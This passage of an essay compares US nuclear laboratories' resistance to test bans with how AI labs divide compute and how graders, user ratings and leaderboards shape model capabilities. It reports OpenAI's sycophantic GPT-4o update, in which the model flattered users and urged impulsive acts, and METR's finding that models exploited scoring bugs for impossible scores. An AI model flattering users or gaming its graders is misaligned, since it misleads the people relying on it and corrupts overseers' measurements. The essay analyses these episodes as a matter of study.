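Leonard's archives point to other causes as well. The Joint Chiefs had opposed the test ban since at least March 1977. Carter's political advisers feared that a Senate fight over it would sink SALT II, a treaty limiting missiles and bombers, and in July 1978 Carter wrote that SALT was more important. The Energy Department also hardened its terms. Donald Kerr, its official in charge of weapons, accepted a three-year ban at a White House meeting that month, but in August he told Congress that the department would support it only if testing resumed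 automatically afterwards. Kerr later succeeded Agnew at Los Alamos.

Carter's directive of May 1978 may have strengthened the laboratories' resistance. It provided for limited safety and reliability tests after five years unless a programme of safeguards had by then made them unnecessary. Laboratory managers who preferred testing therefore had little reason to make the safeguards work. By the end of Carter's term, a memo published by the State Department projected an increase to about 20 tests a year, with the laboratories told to be ready to stop if a ban came.

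### The same resources not to test

Hugh Gusterson, the anthropologist who studied both laboratories, arrived in Livermore in 1987 as a graduate student and found its managers on the defensive. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had suspended tests for eighteen months and challenged the United States to join him. In an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, Gusterson argued that Livermore's main product was the nuclear test, since other sites manufactured the finished weapons. A ban would have ended the experiments through which young designers learned the job and colleagues decided whose judgement to trust.

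Livermore's managers held that nobody could be sure of ageing weapons without tests. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, was the only staff member to disagree in public. He told Congress that experienced designers could keep the weapons reliable by building fresh copies as the old ones wore out. The laboratories won that argument in the late 1980s. But the Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990 and collapsed the following year, which removed the rival and most of the demand for new designs.

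In 1992 Senator Mark Hatfield attached a testing moratorium to a bill that funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas. President George H. W. Bush disliked the moratorium but wanted the accelerator, because he thought he needed it to win the state in that year's election. He signed the bill on 2 October, nine days after what proved to be the last American test, and the United States was still observing the moratorium thirty years later (National Geographic, 2022).

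The law allowed up to fifteen more tests to prepare the weapons for a permanent ban. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's Energy Secretary, feared that these tests would lead back to regular testing. In May 1993 she summoned the laboratory directors to Washington for two days to explain why they needed the tests. She also invited three physicists who favoured a ban, Kidder, Drell and Frank von Hippel of Princeton, to argue with the directors in front of her.

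Gusterson interviewed ten people who were there, including O'Leary. Their accounts differ, but all agree that it went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories received the same resources as they had for testing. The resulting programme, Stockpile Stewardship, began at $4.5 billion a year and had passed $8 billion by 2015. Livermore got the world's most powerful laser, Los Alamos got a machine for X-raying mock implosions, and both got some of the world's fastest computers.

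Within a decade, Livermore's managers went from insisting that tests were essential to saying that they were not, and built a consensus among the staff for the new position. Government money probably did less to end testing than to stop the laboratories' directors from campaigning to bring it back. The offer made at the meeting was explicitly about resources, which suggests that the government partly bought the laboratories' agreement. But the directors were negotiating from weakness, after the moratorium had passed and the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the money also paid for scientific tools that they had not had in 1978.

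The bargain had a drawback for people who wanted less weapons work as well as fewer explosions. Kidder had proposed replacing old warheads with identical copies, roughly as the Russians went on to do. Under Stockpile Stewardship, designers instead alter the weapons as they refurbish them and vouch for the result. Kidder objected to this, as did Richard Garwin, the physicist who had proposed the small missile submarines. After he retired, Peurifoy became, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a strong critic of refurbishments that moved the weapons further from the versions the laboratories had tested. Copying would also have satisfied the test ban, but it would have given designers much less to do.

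### Whether the knowledge fades

In the lecture *Without Testing*, Los Alamos plutonium specialist Martz (2014) called nuclear testing "the world's biggest shortcut." Designers needed to know only enough to build a device and make a good guess about its performance. They then exploded it in Nevada and, if it worked, froze the design and copied it. Sometimes a device failed and they could not fully explain why.

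Without nuclear tests, the laboratories had to study a warhead's parts to predict how the whole would behave. One difficulty is that when the explosive crushes the hollow plutonium core, specks of metal fly into the hot gas at its centre and cool it. If the gas cools too much, the fusion that boosts the explosion may fail. In the early 1990s the laboratories did not know how large the specks were, how fast they mixed with the gas, or whether old plutonium would behave differently. They measured such effects one at a time, put the results into a simulation of the whole warhead, and checked the simulation against new experiments and the records of more than 1,000 past tests.

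In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that much of the skill of designing nuclear weapons is tacit, existing in people and not in documents or equations. They based this on the history of the weapons and designers' own recollections. If design stopped and the experienced people trained no successors, a country that wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them more than copy them. In that limited sense, nuclear weapons could be "uninvented", and even a test ban might cause some of the skill to be lost.

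If they are right, a pause becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts, which helps anyone who wants the limit to hold. Laboratory managers could use the same argument to ask for money to keep designers in practice. Martz accepted the danger, saying that Los Alamos had lost both the tests and the new designs from which its designers had learned. But he said the laboratories had also gained knowledge that the testing generation never had, because that generation could manage without it.

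Understanding how plutonium behaves is different from having the judgement to design a bomb, though, and it is hard to tell whether that judgement has survived. A retired designer told Gusterson in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a computer code was like a drunk driver, wrongly sure of their judgement. In 2012 the Energy Department complained that shots on Livermore's new laser were producing less energy than the simulations had predicted. The laser's former director had expected a shot to release more energy than the laser delivered by the end of that year, but none did until December 2022. The laser's designers could at least see that their codes were wrong, but nobody has been able to check a code against a new American warhead explosion since 1992.

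## Who gets computing power inside an AI lab

A new training method remains unproven until somebody runs it on a large enough model, and only a few people in a frontier lab can approve a run of that size. Without their approval, an AI researcher can get stuck.

In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, then at Google, photographed a board game and asked Gemini, Google's flagship model, who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival companies' models could answer. Dai wanted to build AI that understands images better, but he concluded that he would never get enough compute for it inside Google, so he left and founded a start-up, Elorian. He told the story to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in The Star as *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026).

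Compute allocation also affects what researchers ask for. Dai said that people at Google who want more compute often pick short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders find such work easier to justify. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said some researchers at the top labs work on language models although their interests lie elsewhere. Researchers who join the big training run get chips and promotions, while others may get no chips at all. A list of a lab's rejected proposals would therefore understate the effect, since many researchers never propose the work they would rather do.

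### How OpenAI divides its chips

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on a podcast in the autumn of 2025 that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, decided how much compute went to research and how much to products. He said Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen divided the research share, and a small team moved chips from finished projects to new ones. The amounts change often, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter.

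OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times report published in The Irish Times that drew on ten current and former employees. Several people close to the company said that researchers working outside language models were often refused, or got too little compute to find out whether their ideas worked. A former senior employee recalled feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets."

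Chen rejected this description. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of OpenAI's compute and investment, with hundreds of bottom-up projects.

Chen and the unhappy researchers could both be right. Of the 300 or so projects on Chen's list, at most fifteen get large blocks of compute. OpenAI has not published their share of research compute, but suppose it is 80%. Each of the fifteen would then get a little over 5%, and the other 285 would get about 0.07% each, some 76 times less. OpenAI could therefore devote nearly all its compute to long-term research and still leave most projects with too little to produce convincing results.

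Long-term research can also continue a lab's current approach. Pachocki told the podcast Unsupervised Learning in 2026 that OpenAI reserves a very large share of its compute for the most scalable approaches to general intelligence, even when that isn't the most efficient use at the time. He added that long-term research had gradually separated from the short-term plans for ChatGPT. Chiang summarises the conversation in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*. Such a reserve protects research from the product side, but it doesn't help a researcher whose idea competes with the approach the leaders think most scalable.

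There are few published estimates of how labs divide their compute overall. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and the rest to running models for users. Only a minority of the research money paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. Chen similarly said in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* that exploration gets more compute than training the finished model.

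The largest part of a lab's research compute goes to experiments, where leaders have the most choice. These experiments determine most of what goes into a final training run before it starts.

Researchers increasingly compete with users for chips. Popular products bring in money for future chips, but running them leaves fewer for research now. The cost of running OpenAI's models quadrupled in 2025, according to The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*, which would put it at around $8 billion if Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is about right. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reported that Brockman complained in a video at the end of 2025 that demand for features such as image generation was making it hard to launch anything new or invest in research.

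### Tworek, Pachocki and continual learning

Jerry Tworek led OpenAI's work on reasoning, the once unpopular bet that produced o1. He then wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it has already learned.

Ordinary use doesn't change a model's connection strengths. A model that fails at a job will keep failing in the same way unless somebody retrains it or adds a note about the failure to its instructions. Tworek thinks this is a basic barrier. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he says models don't have a very good way to update their "internal knowledge based on failure."

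People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing design, built around large language models, was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026, after seven years, to do research that he said was hard to do at OpenAI.

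Pachocki thinks OpenAI is already working on the problem. He said on the podcast Unsupervised Learning that continual learning is "really the thing that we're building." He prefers in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from the material it is given while its connection strengths stay the same. For instance, a model might read a company's manual and its own notes from last week, then use them in its work. Pachocki traces the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and expects this kind of learning to keep improving as models grow.

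The two men therefore wanted much the same capability but disagreed about how to get it. OpenAI's decision affected the form of continual learning and who would work on each version. Tworek later founded Core Automation, which aims to develop new learning algorithms beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*.

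Pachocki was an early backer of the reasoning project, when it was an alternative to the main programme. He now runs the main programme, and any alternative would take chips from it. The Polaris office may likewise have forgotten counterforce sooner because Levering Smith opposed it.

### The image and video teams

People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the teams behind OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and its image generator, DALL-E, felt neglected and short of resources because their work seemed less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said OpenAI had also wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. This was around the time of Altman's "code red" order to improve ChatGPT.

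In March 2026 OpenAI abruptly shut Sora to free scarce computing power, according to The Economist's *Silicon ceiling* (2026). The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the chips were for coding and business products. OpenAI's traffic grew from 6 billion to 15 billion tokens (chunks of text) a minute between October and March.

Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, a summary of an interview with Brockman, reports instead that OpenAI did not shut Sora down but moved its compute to the reasoning models. Most likely the company closed the app and kept some of the research, though the summary may be wrong. Altman and Brockman appeared together on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, and its description listed "Why Sora got cut" among the topics.

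According to Machine Heart, Brockman also said that OpenAI had only two top priorities, a personal assistant and an agent that can solve hard problems for users, and that there wasn't enough compute for both. That left little chance of compute for a video generator. Image generation survived, and the Core Memory description mentions a forthcoming image model. One plausible reason it survived is that people make images within ChatGPT, whereas Sora was a separate product that needed its own audience.

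When rivals will pay for every spare chip, an internal team has to seem more valuable to the company than the rent those chips could earn, even if the company has no other use for them. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, now earns more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies. Meanwhile, its head, Elon Musk, has sidelined Grok Imagine, its image and video project.

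### Google's three claimants

Google has faced this choice for longer, because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and owns a large cloud business that rents them out. Google Cloud's customers include Anthropic and Meta, which compete with Gemini. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, and the search business want the same chips, a three-way competition that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni described to Bloomberg.

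Researchers had more freedom when the models were small. At Google Brain, each researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal market where prices rose and fell with demand. Anna Goldie, who worked there, remembered colleagues pooling their credits or using those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. In 2023 Google merged Brain with its other AI lab, DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure.

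Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai said it shrinks whenever the company trains a large model. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one big training run, and some people abandoned their work. Google told Bloomberg that its "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute balances the needs of today's customers and users against long-term research.

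Two accounts conflict on how Google's cloud business and Gemini have fared in competing for computing power. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports an October interview in which the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google allocates compute to DeepMind's frontier research first and then plans for its other businesses. Pichai described this as "forgoing short-term revenues," but did not say how much revenue or how many chips were involved.

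Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells forecasts to investors, argued in August in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google's cloud business had won. Their main evidence was that more than 20% of TPU shipments from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 would go straight to Anthropic, on top of the hundreds of thousands of TPUs it already rented. In October, Anthropic's stock-market filing showed roughly $400 billion of compute commitments tied to Google's chips (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Google's TPU Moment*).

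Kan and colleagues also put the odds of Google returning to the top at zero. Less than three months later, on 28 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index, although only selected users could try the model at the time. Selling so many chips may have slowed Gemini's development, but it didn't prevent Google from regaining first place.

The timing of Google's decisions can reconcile Pichai's account with the shipment figures. He said that today's supply reflects choices he made in 2024 and that Google plans two to three years ahead. DeepMind can have first claim on every uncommitted chip and still not get those the cloud business had already promised to Anthropic. Anyone who wants to change the balance in 2028 would have to be in the planning meetings now.

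Paying customers can also get less computing power than they want. In June 2026, Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because demand exceeded capacity, and Meta told its staff to conserve tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*). One person told Reuters that some of the cloud division's leaders expected the lab's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, to ease the tension over TPUs (*Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*).

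Noam Shazeer's case suggests that even great seniority gives a researcher limited protection against losing compute. He co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring him back from his own start-up, and he became a co-leader of Gemini. Less than two years later he told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI, according to the Wall Street Journal article *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026).

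Shazeer did not give that reason when he announced his move in June 2026. He said only that he was excited to join an exceptional team, according to The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*. OpenAI had been recruiting hard from its rivals for a year, and people leave jobs for several reasons at once. The timing makes it likely that the cut played some part, but it doesn't support a stronger claim.

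Google also uses compute to persuade people to stay. Goldie said the company offered her more of it when she was about to leave and found a start-up. Such offers change what a lab works on, and their size depends partly on how much the lab wants to keep the person. A researcher with an equally good idea but no investors waiting wouldn't have received that offer.

### A method that needs scale

Some ideas work only above a certain scale, and a lab that tests everything with few chips will reject them. Suppose a lab's standard training method gains 10 points on a test each time the number of chips goes up tenfold. One researcher proposes a method that starts much lower but gains 20 points each time. Another proposes a method that scores 5 points below the standard one at every scale. In a small test, both look worse than the standard method, but the first would overtake it with enough chips.

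| Chips, for one month | Standard method | Late bloomer | Weak method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 65 | 55 |

A new method might outperform the standard one only above about 3,200 chips. If its inventor asks for 10,000 chips and gets 1,000, a common sort of compromise when everybody wants more, the new method might score 45 against the standard method's 50. At the next review, the managers see that the project has used its chips for a month without showing a gain, so they give its share to somebody else.

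The managers tested the idea and followed the evidence, so no one behaved badly. At 1,000 chips, the late bloomer and the weak method have exactly the same score. If the managers had tested both at 100 chips to save money, the weak method would have scored 10 points higher and they would have preferred it.

A second small run would have distinguished the late bloomer from the weak method. Between 100 and 1,000 chips, the late bloomer's deficit shrinks from 15 points to 5, while the weak method's stays at 5. The extra run uses a tenth of the computing power of the run the managers had approved. They need to ask both how large the gap is and how it changes with the size of the run.

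Real results are harder to interpret. Two runs of the same method can differ by a few points, which would hide a slowly closing gap. A new method may also catch up with the standard one and then level off, so a trend over small runs is only a reason to try a larger one. The standard method will have had years of tuning, and a new method may trail partly because it hasn't. The standard method also keeps improving. If the main team finds another 5 points before the new method gets its chips, the new method's advantage at 10,000 will be gone.

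The managers' strongest defence is that most ideas that look poor in a small trial really are poor. Suppose that one proposal in twenty works well only at large scale. Full trials of all twenty would take 200,000 chips for a month to find that one. Two small runs of each would take 22,000 chips for a month, and full trials of the three most promising would take another 30,000, so together they would use about a quarter as much. No lab has enough chips to test every idea at the size its inventor wants and still train the model its customers are waiting for.

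An outsider who hears that a lab gave a good idea too little computing power can ask whether the project ever got a run of the size its supporters said they needed, and whether the people who refused said in advance what result would change their minds. The complaint that OpenAI granted amounts too small to validate research is more worrying than a plain refusal, because such a grant produces a bad result that managers can later hold against the idea.

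According to the Financial Times, Pachocki's objection to Tworek was scientific, which is the kind of judgement a chief scientist is there to make, while the image and video teams lost out because their work had less to do with ChatGPT. Both reasons are legitimate, but later experiments could prove only the first one wrong, because the second reflects how much OpenAI cared about video.

The best evidence probably comes from what happens after people leave. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training. He and a colleague, Misha Laskin, believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier and weren't sure Google would pursue it, so they left in 2024 to found ReflectionAI. They were right about the method, and Google had taken it up by 2025. If Google did give the idea too little compute in 2024,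 it was somewhat delayed and lost two good researchers.

Stories like Antonoglou's are also more likely to reach reporters, because researchers who left over an idea that later failed have less reason to talk about it. The published cases therefore make labs look worse at choosing ideas than they are. Tworek's and Dai's companies are too new to be evidence either way.

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to a safety team, but half a dozen people told Fortune that the team got far less through the ordinary quarterly budget. A lab can easily promise a share of its total compute, but outsiders will struggle to check whether the team received it. This suggests that advocates for neglected work, including safety, could ask for a run of a stated size by a stated date, which the project keeps even if a big training run comes along. That promise would be harder to take back. It would also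 make the lab less flexible, so managers who have just promised a model to customers will resist it.

Unlike warhead designers, who could not rent a nuclear test, AI researchers can leave a lab and rent computing power elsewhere. Goldie's start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, raised $335 million, and she said its compute was on a par with what Google had offered her to stay. She no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me" for permission. A refusal inside a lab is therefore less final than it looks, at least for an idea that can be tested with a few hundred million dollars. An idea that can be proven only at the scale of a frontier training run still needs approval from someone like Pachocki or Pichai.

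## How scores, user ratings and training tasks choose capabilities

A project that wins computing power still has to show results, and in a frontier lab that usually means a score. Managers use scores to choose between versions of a model, and post-training uses them more directly, by pushing the model towards whatever scores well. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so for about 18 months its gains came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. During that time, the people who wrote OpenAI's tasks and marking schemes probably influenced its models more than the people who had chosen the pre-training data.

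First, someone picks a task and gives the model a way to attempt it, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Someone then writes a grader, such as a program that checks the answer or a second model that marks it against a list of criteria. Since a lab wants several things at once, someone also decides how much each grade counts.

Reinforcement learning works only if some of the model's attempts at a task succeed and others fail, because otherwise the scores give no information about which behaviour to strengthen. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in early 2026, and heard that buyers of training tasks want ones the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. Training therefore favours skills that a model has begun to show, and a lab that wants an entirely new skill has to start with easier steps towards it.

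The procedure doesn't check whether the grade matches what its designer intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. Staff traced the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Its reward for playful language had favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained two-thirds of its uses of "goblin".

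OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased in nearly the same proportion without that personality. Some of the model's answers then became training examples for later models. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress mentions of the creatures.

### Why code came first

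Training a model on graded answers requires many grades. If a model attempts 1,000 tasks 64 times each, 64,000 answers must be graded. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 10,000 hours, about six years of full-time work. A program's tests run in seconds, and software can check a mathematical proof without a mathematician if the proof is in a formal language. OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems for this reason.

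Code also brings in revenue, and mathematics brings prestige, so it is hard to tell how much of the labs' interest comes from easy marking. Mathematics is easy to mark but earns little directly, while office work is worth a lot to customers but is hard to mark. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, partly because the skills don't transfer well, and that demand for office tasks was growing fast. Neither easy marking nor revenue alone can explain both the early focus on mathematics and the shift towards office work. One founder thought labs cared most about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable."

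Spending money can also make work easier to grade. Suppliers build copies of office software for training models, in which a program can check what the model did. A simple website copy costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of Slack, the workplace messaging service, at around $300,000. So when a lab says it can't train on some kind of work, it may be because nobody has paid for a grader. Money helps less with creative writing, because experts disagree about what is good.

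The grader also affects what a model learns within a field. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a coding task may pass the tests, but some are better engineered. If the tests are the only grade, training does not reward the better engineering.

### The market for training tasks

Labs write some of these tasks themselves and buy others. Barber and Denain heard that a typical task costs between $200 and $2,000 and that contracts often reach six or seven figures a quarter. They also heard that a lab pays four or five times as much to keep a task from its rivals. Mechanize, the start-up whose engineers Google hired, estimated that training on one task uses about $2,400 of compute, so a bad task can waste more money in training than it cost to buy.

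Some sellers are tiny. Halluminate, which has nine employees, sells simulated finance work to four leading American labs and has reached annualised revenue in the mid eight figures, according to *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026). That is probably around $50 million, or more than $5 million per employee. Older suppliers of human-labelled data have entered the same business, including Mercor, which bought the environment builder Deeptune in July, according to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026).

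People at the labs also invest in the suppliers. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the investors when Bespoke Labs raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, invested in Plato, which builds simulated jobs for agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Someone who invests in a supplier and helps to choose training tasks would also have a financial reason to favour that supplier's kind of work.

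The size of the market is uncertain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions a year, likely to grow three to five times into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would be only $450 million. Wing, an investor in Bespoke Labs, had little reason to understate the market, so the $1 billion was probably an ambition, or covered more kinds of work.

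Training tasks cost little compared with chips. OpenAI's research compute alone was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026, while $1 million buys between 500 and 5,000 tasks at the usual prices. Tasks are therefore a cheap way to influence what models learn. A charity or a government could commission tasks in a neglected field and offer them to every lab, but the labs would still have to agree to spend compute on them.

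### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

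OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combined several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

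An invented example shows how changing a signal's weight can do this. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model tries a frank answer and a flattering one. The frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and the flattering one scores 0.7. On user ratings, they score 0.4 and 0.9 respectively.

| Weight on user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
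| 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 | Frankness |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.74 | Frankness |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.78 | Flattery |

The change comes when the weight on user ratings reaches about 29%. A team that raised the weight from 20% to 40% to give users more say would get a flattering model that nobody had asked for. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally gave good results, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some of the expert testers, who try out each new version by hand, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and released the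 update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check on this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to win it again in the trial. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence, but they were the hardest to quantify.

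Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the user numbers looked good. This is the company's own account, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. It didn't name the people who made the decision or describe what anyone argued. But several of its admissions, including that staff had raised doubts, are against its own interest, which makes them more credible.

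### What leaderboards reward

Labs also compete on public scores. Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023, lets anyone ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and a 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of the votes between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. In March 2025, just before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 including the leaderboard for images.

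To measure the advantage of submitting several versions, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, a difference due to chance, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Choosing the best of many versions can therefore raise a model's rank even if the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good versions had the same margin of error as the identical copies, the highest score would be about 20 points too high.

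Meta also entered a different model from the one it released. The Verge reported that the Llama 4 Maverick near the top of the Arena was an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that developers couldn't download. Meta said it tries many custom versions, and it denied training on test questions. When the Arena's operators ranked the public version, it placed much lower.

Private testing can raise a score without changing the model, so Singh and colleagues ran a second experiment to see what training on the Arena's data does. They trained a small model three times, with Arena data making up none, 30% or 70% of the mixture, and compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on difficult Arena questions, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The training did not improve the model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice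 test of general knowledge, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

Software developers are overrepresented among the people who vote on the Arena, and a sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A lab that trains for the Arena is therefore training for these voters' interests. The big AI companies also get more of the voters' questions to train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with published weights shared less than a third.

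The study came mostly from Cohere, a company that had its own models on the leaderboard and thought the site was showing them too rarely. Sara Hooker, who wrote about the hardware lottery, was its senior author. The Arena's operators rejected the charge of unfairness and said that any developer could submit more models. The experiment with identical copies is convincing whatever the company's motives, because it doesn't depend on how the site treated anyone. Singh and colleagues also thought it likely that labs had trained on Arena data, but this is less certain because they couldn't see the labs' training data.

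### In defence of scores

Without scores, a lab would have to rely on what its senior people believed. The warhead laboratories show the risk. Tests quickly showed that Livermore's first bombs were weak, but Teller's claims for the X-ray laser lasted for years, partly because nobody could test a finished weapon. A score also gives a junior researcher with a good idea evidence to show a doubtful chief scientist.

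Singh and colleagues wanted better leaderboards, and asked the Arena to publish every score, limit private testing and show models to voters more evenly. The site had become popular because older multiple-choice tests no longer reflected how people used chatbots, and letting the public ask the questions was a reasonable solution.

User ratings can be defended in a similar way. Most ChatGPT users will never meet anyone from OpenAI, so a thumbs-down is one of the few ways they can influence the product. Ignoring ratings would leave the choice to a few employees with their own tastes. The testers who felt something was off in April 2025 were right, but OpenAI hasn't published how often testers have had doubts about an update that turned out well. The thumbs data was flawed because it recorded how people felt right after an answer. Someone who quits a job on the model's advice might rate that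 answer differently a month later.

### Who sets the weights

Several groups inside a lab influence these choices, and the result may be one that none of them intended. According to OpenAI's account of the flattery episode, staff test many small changes separately and then combine them into one update. Each change in the April update had looked beneficial alone. This resembles the bureaucratic politics that scholars found in weapons programmes, except that the teams didn't have to disagree to produce an unintended result. Each team improved its own part, and nobody had a measure of the combined effect.

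Researchers also seem to have more influence than purchasing departments over which tasks a lab buys. According to Wing VC, labs choose suppliers based more on the effect on research than on formal procurement. Executives intervene when a public comparison goes badly. Sam Altman declared the "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025 after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and The Irish Times reported that OpenAI reorganised teams around the chatbot.

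No frontier lab has published figures showing that safety counts as much as capability in its training, and the two often enter the process in different ways. OpenAI says that safety is one of its reward signals, but in 2025 its main safety tests set minimum requirements for release. A model had to pass the tests for deliberate misuse, while the tests for deception and for making things up were mostly used to track progress and could not block a launch. A team only has to reach the minimum on a release test, but every extra point on a benchmark is rewarded, so a team with time to spare has more reason to work on the benchmark.

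A goal with no agreed measure is in an even weaker position. Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how its models should behave, and left for Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with the departure told the Financial Times that Vallone had an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not comment, and Chen's published reply to the newspaper did not address this point. A product team can show that people came back to ChatGPT more often, but it is much harder to show that someone would have been better off using it less.

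Labs put serious effort into one kind of good behaviour, solving tasks honestly. Barber and Denain's interviewees named cheating as a top concern, because rewarding a model for cheating trains it to cheat and wastes the lab's compute. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, described models that exploited bugs in the scoring software to get impossibly high scores. METR noted that the models showed awareness that the user didn't want this. Barber and Denain report that models now cheat less. Safety work has its best chance of success here because labs also need honest task-solving to improve their models' abilities.

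### A public score for cheating

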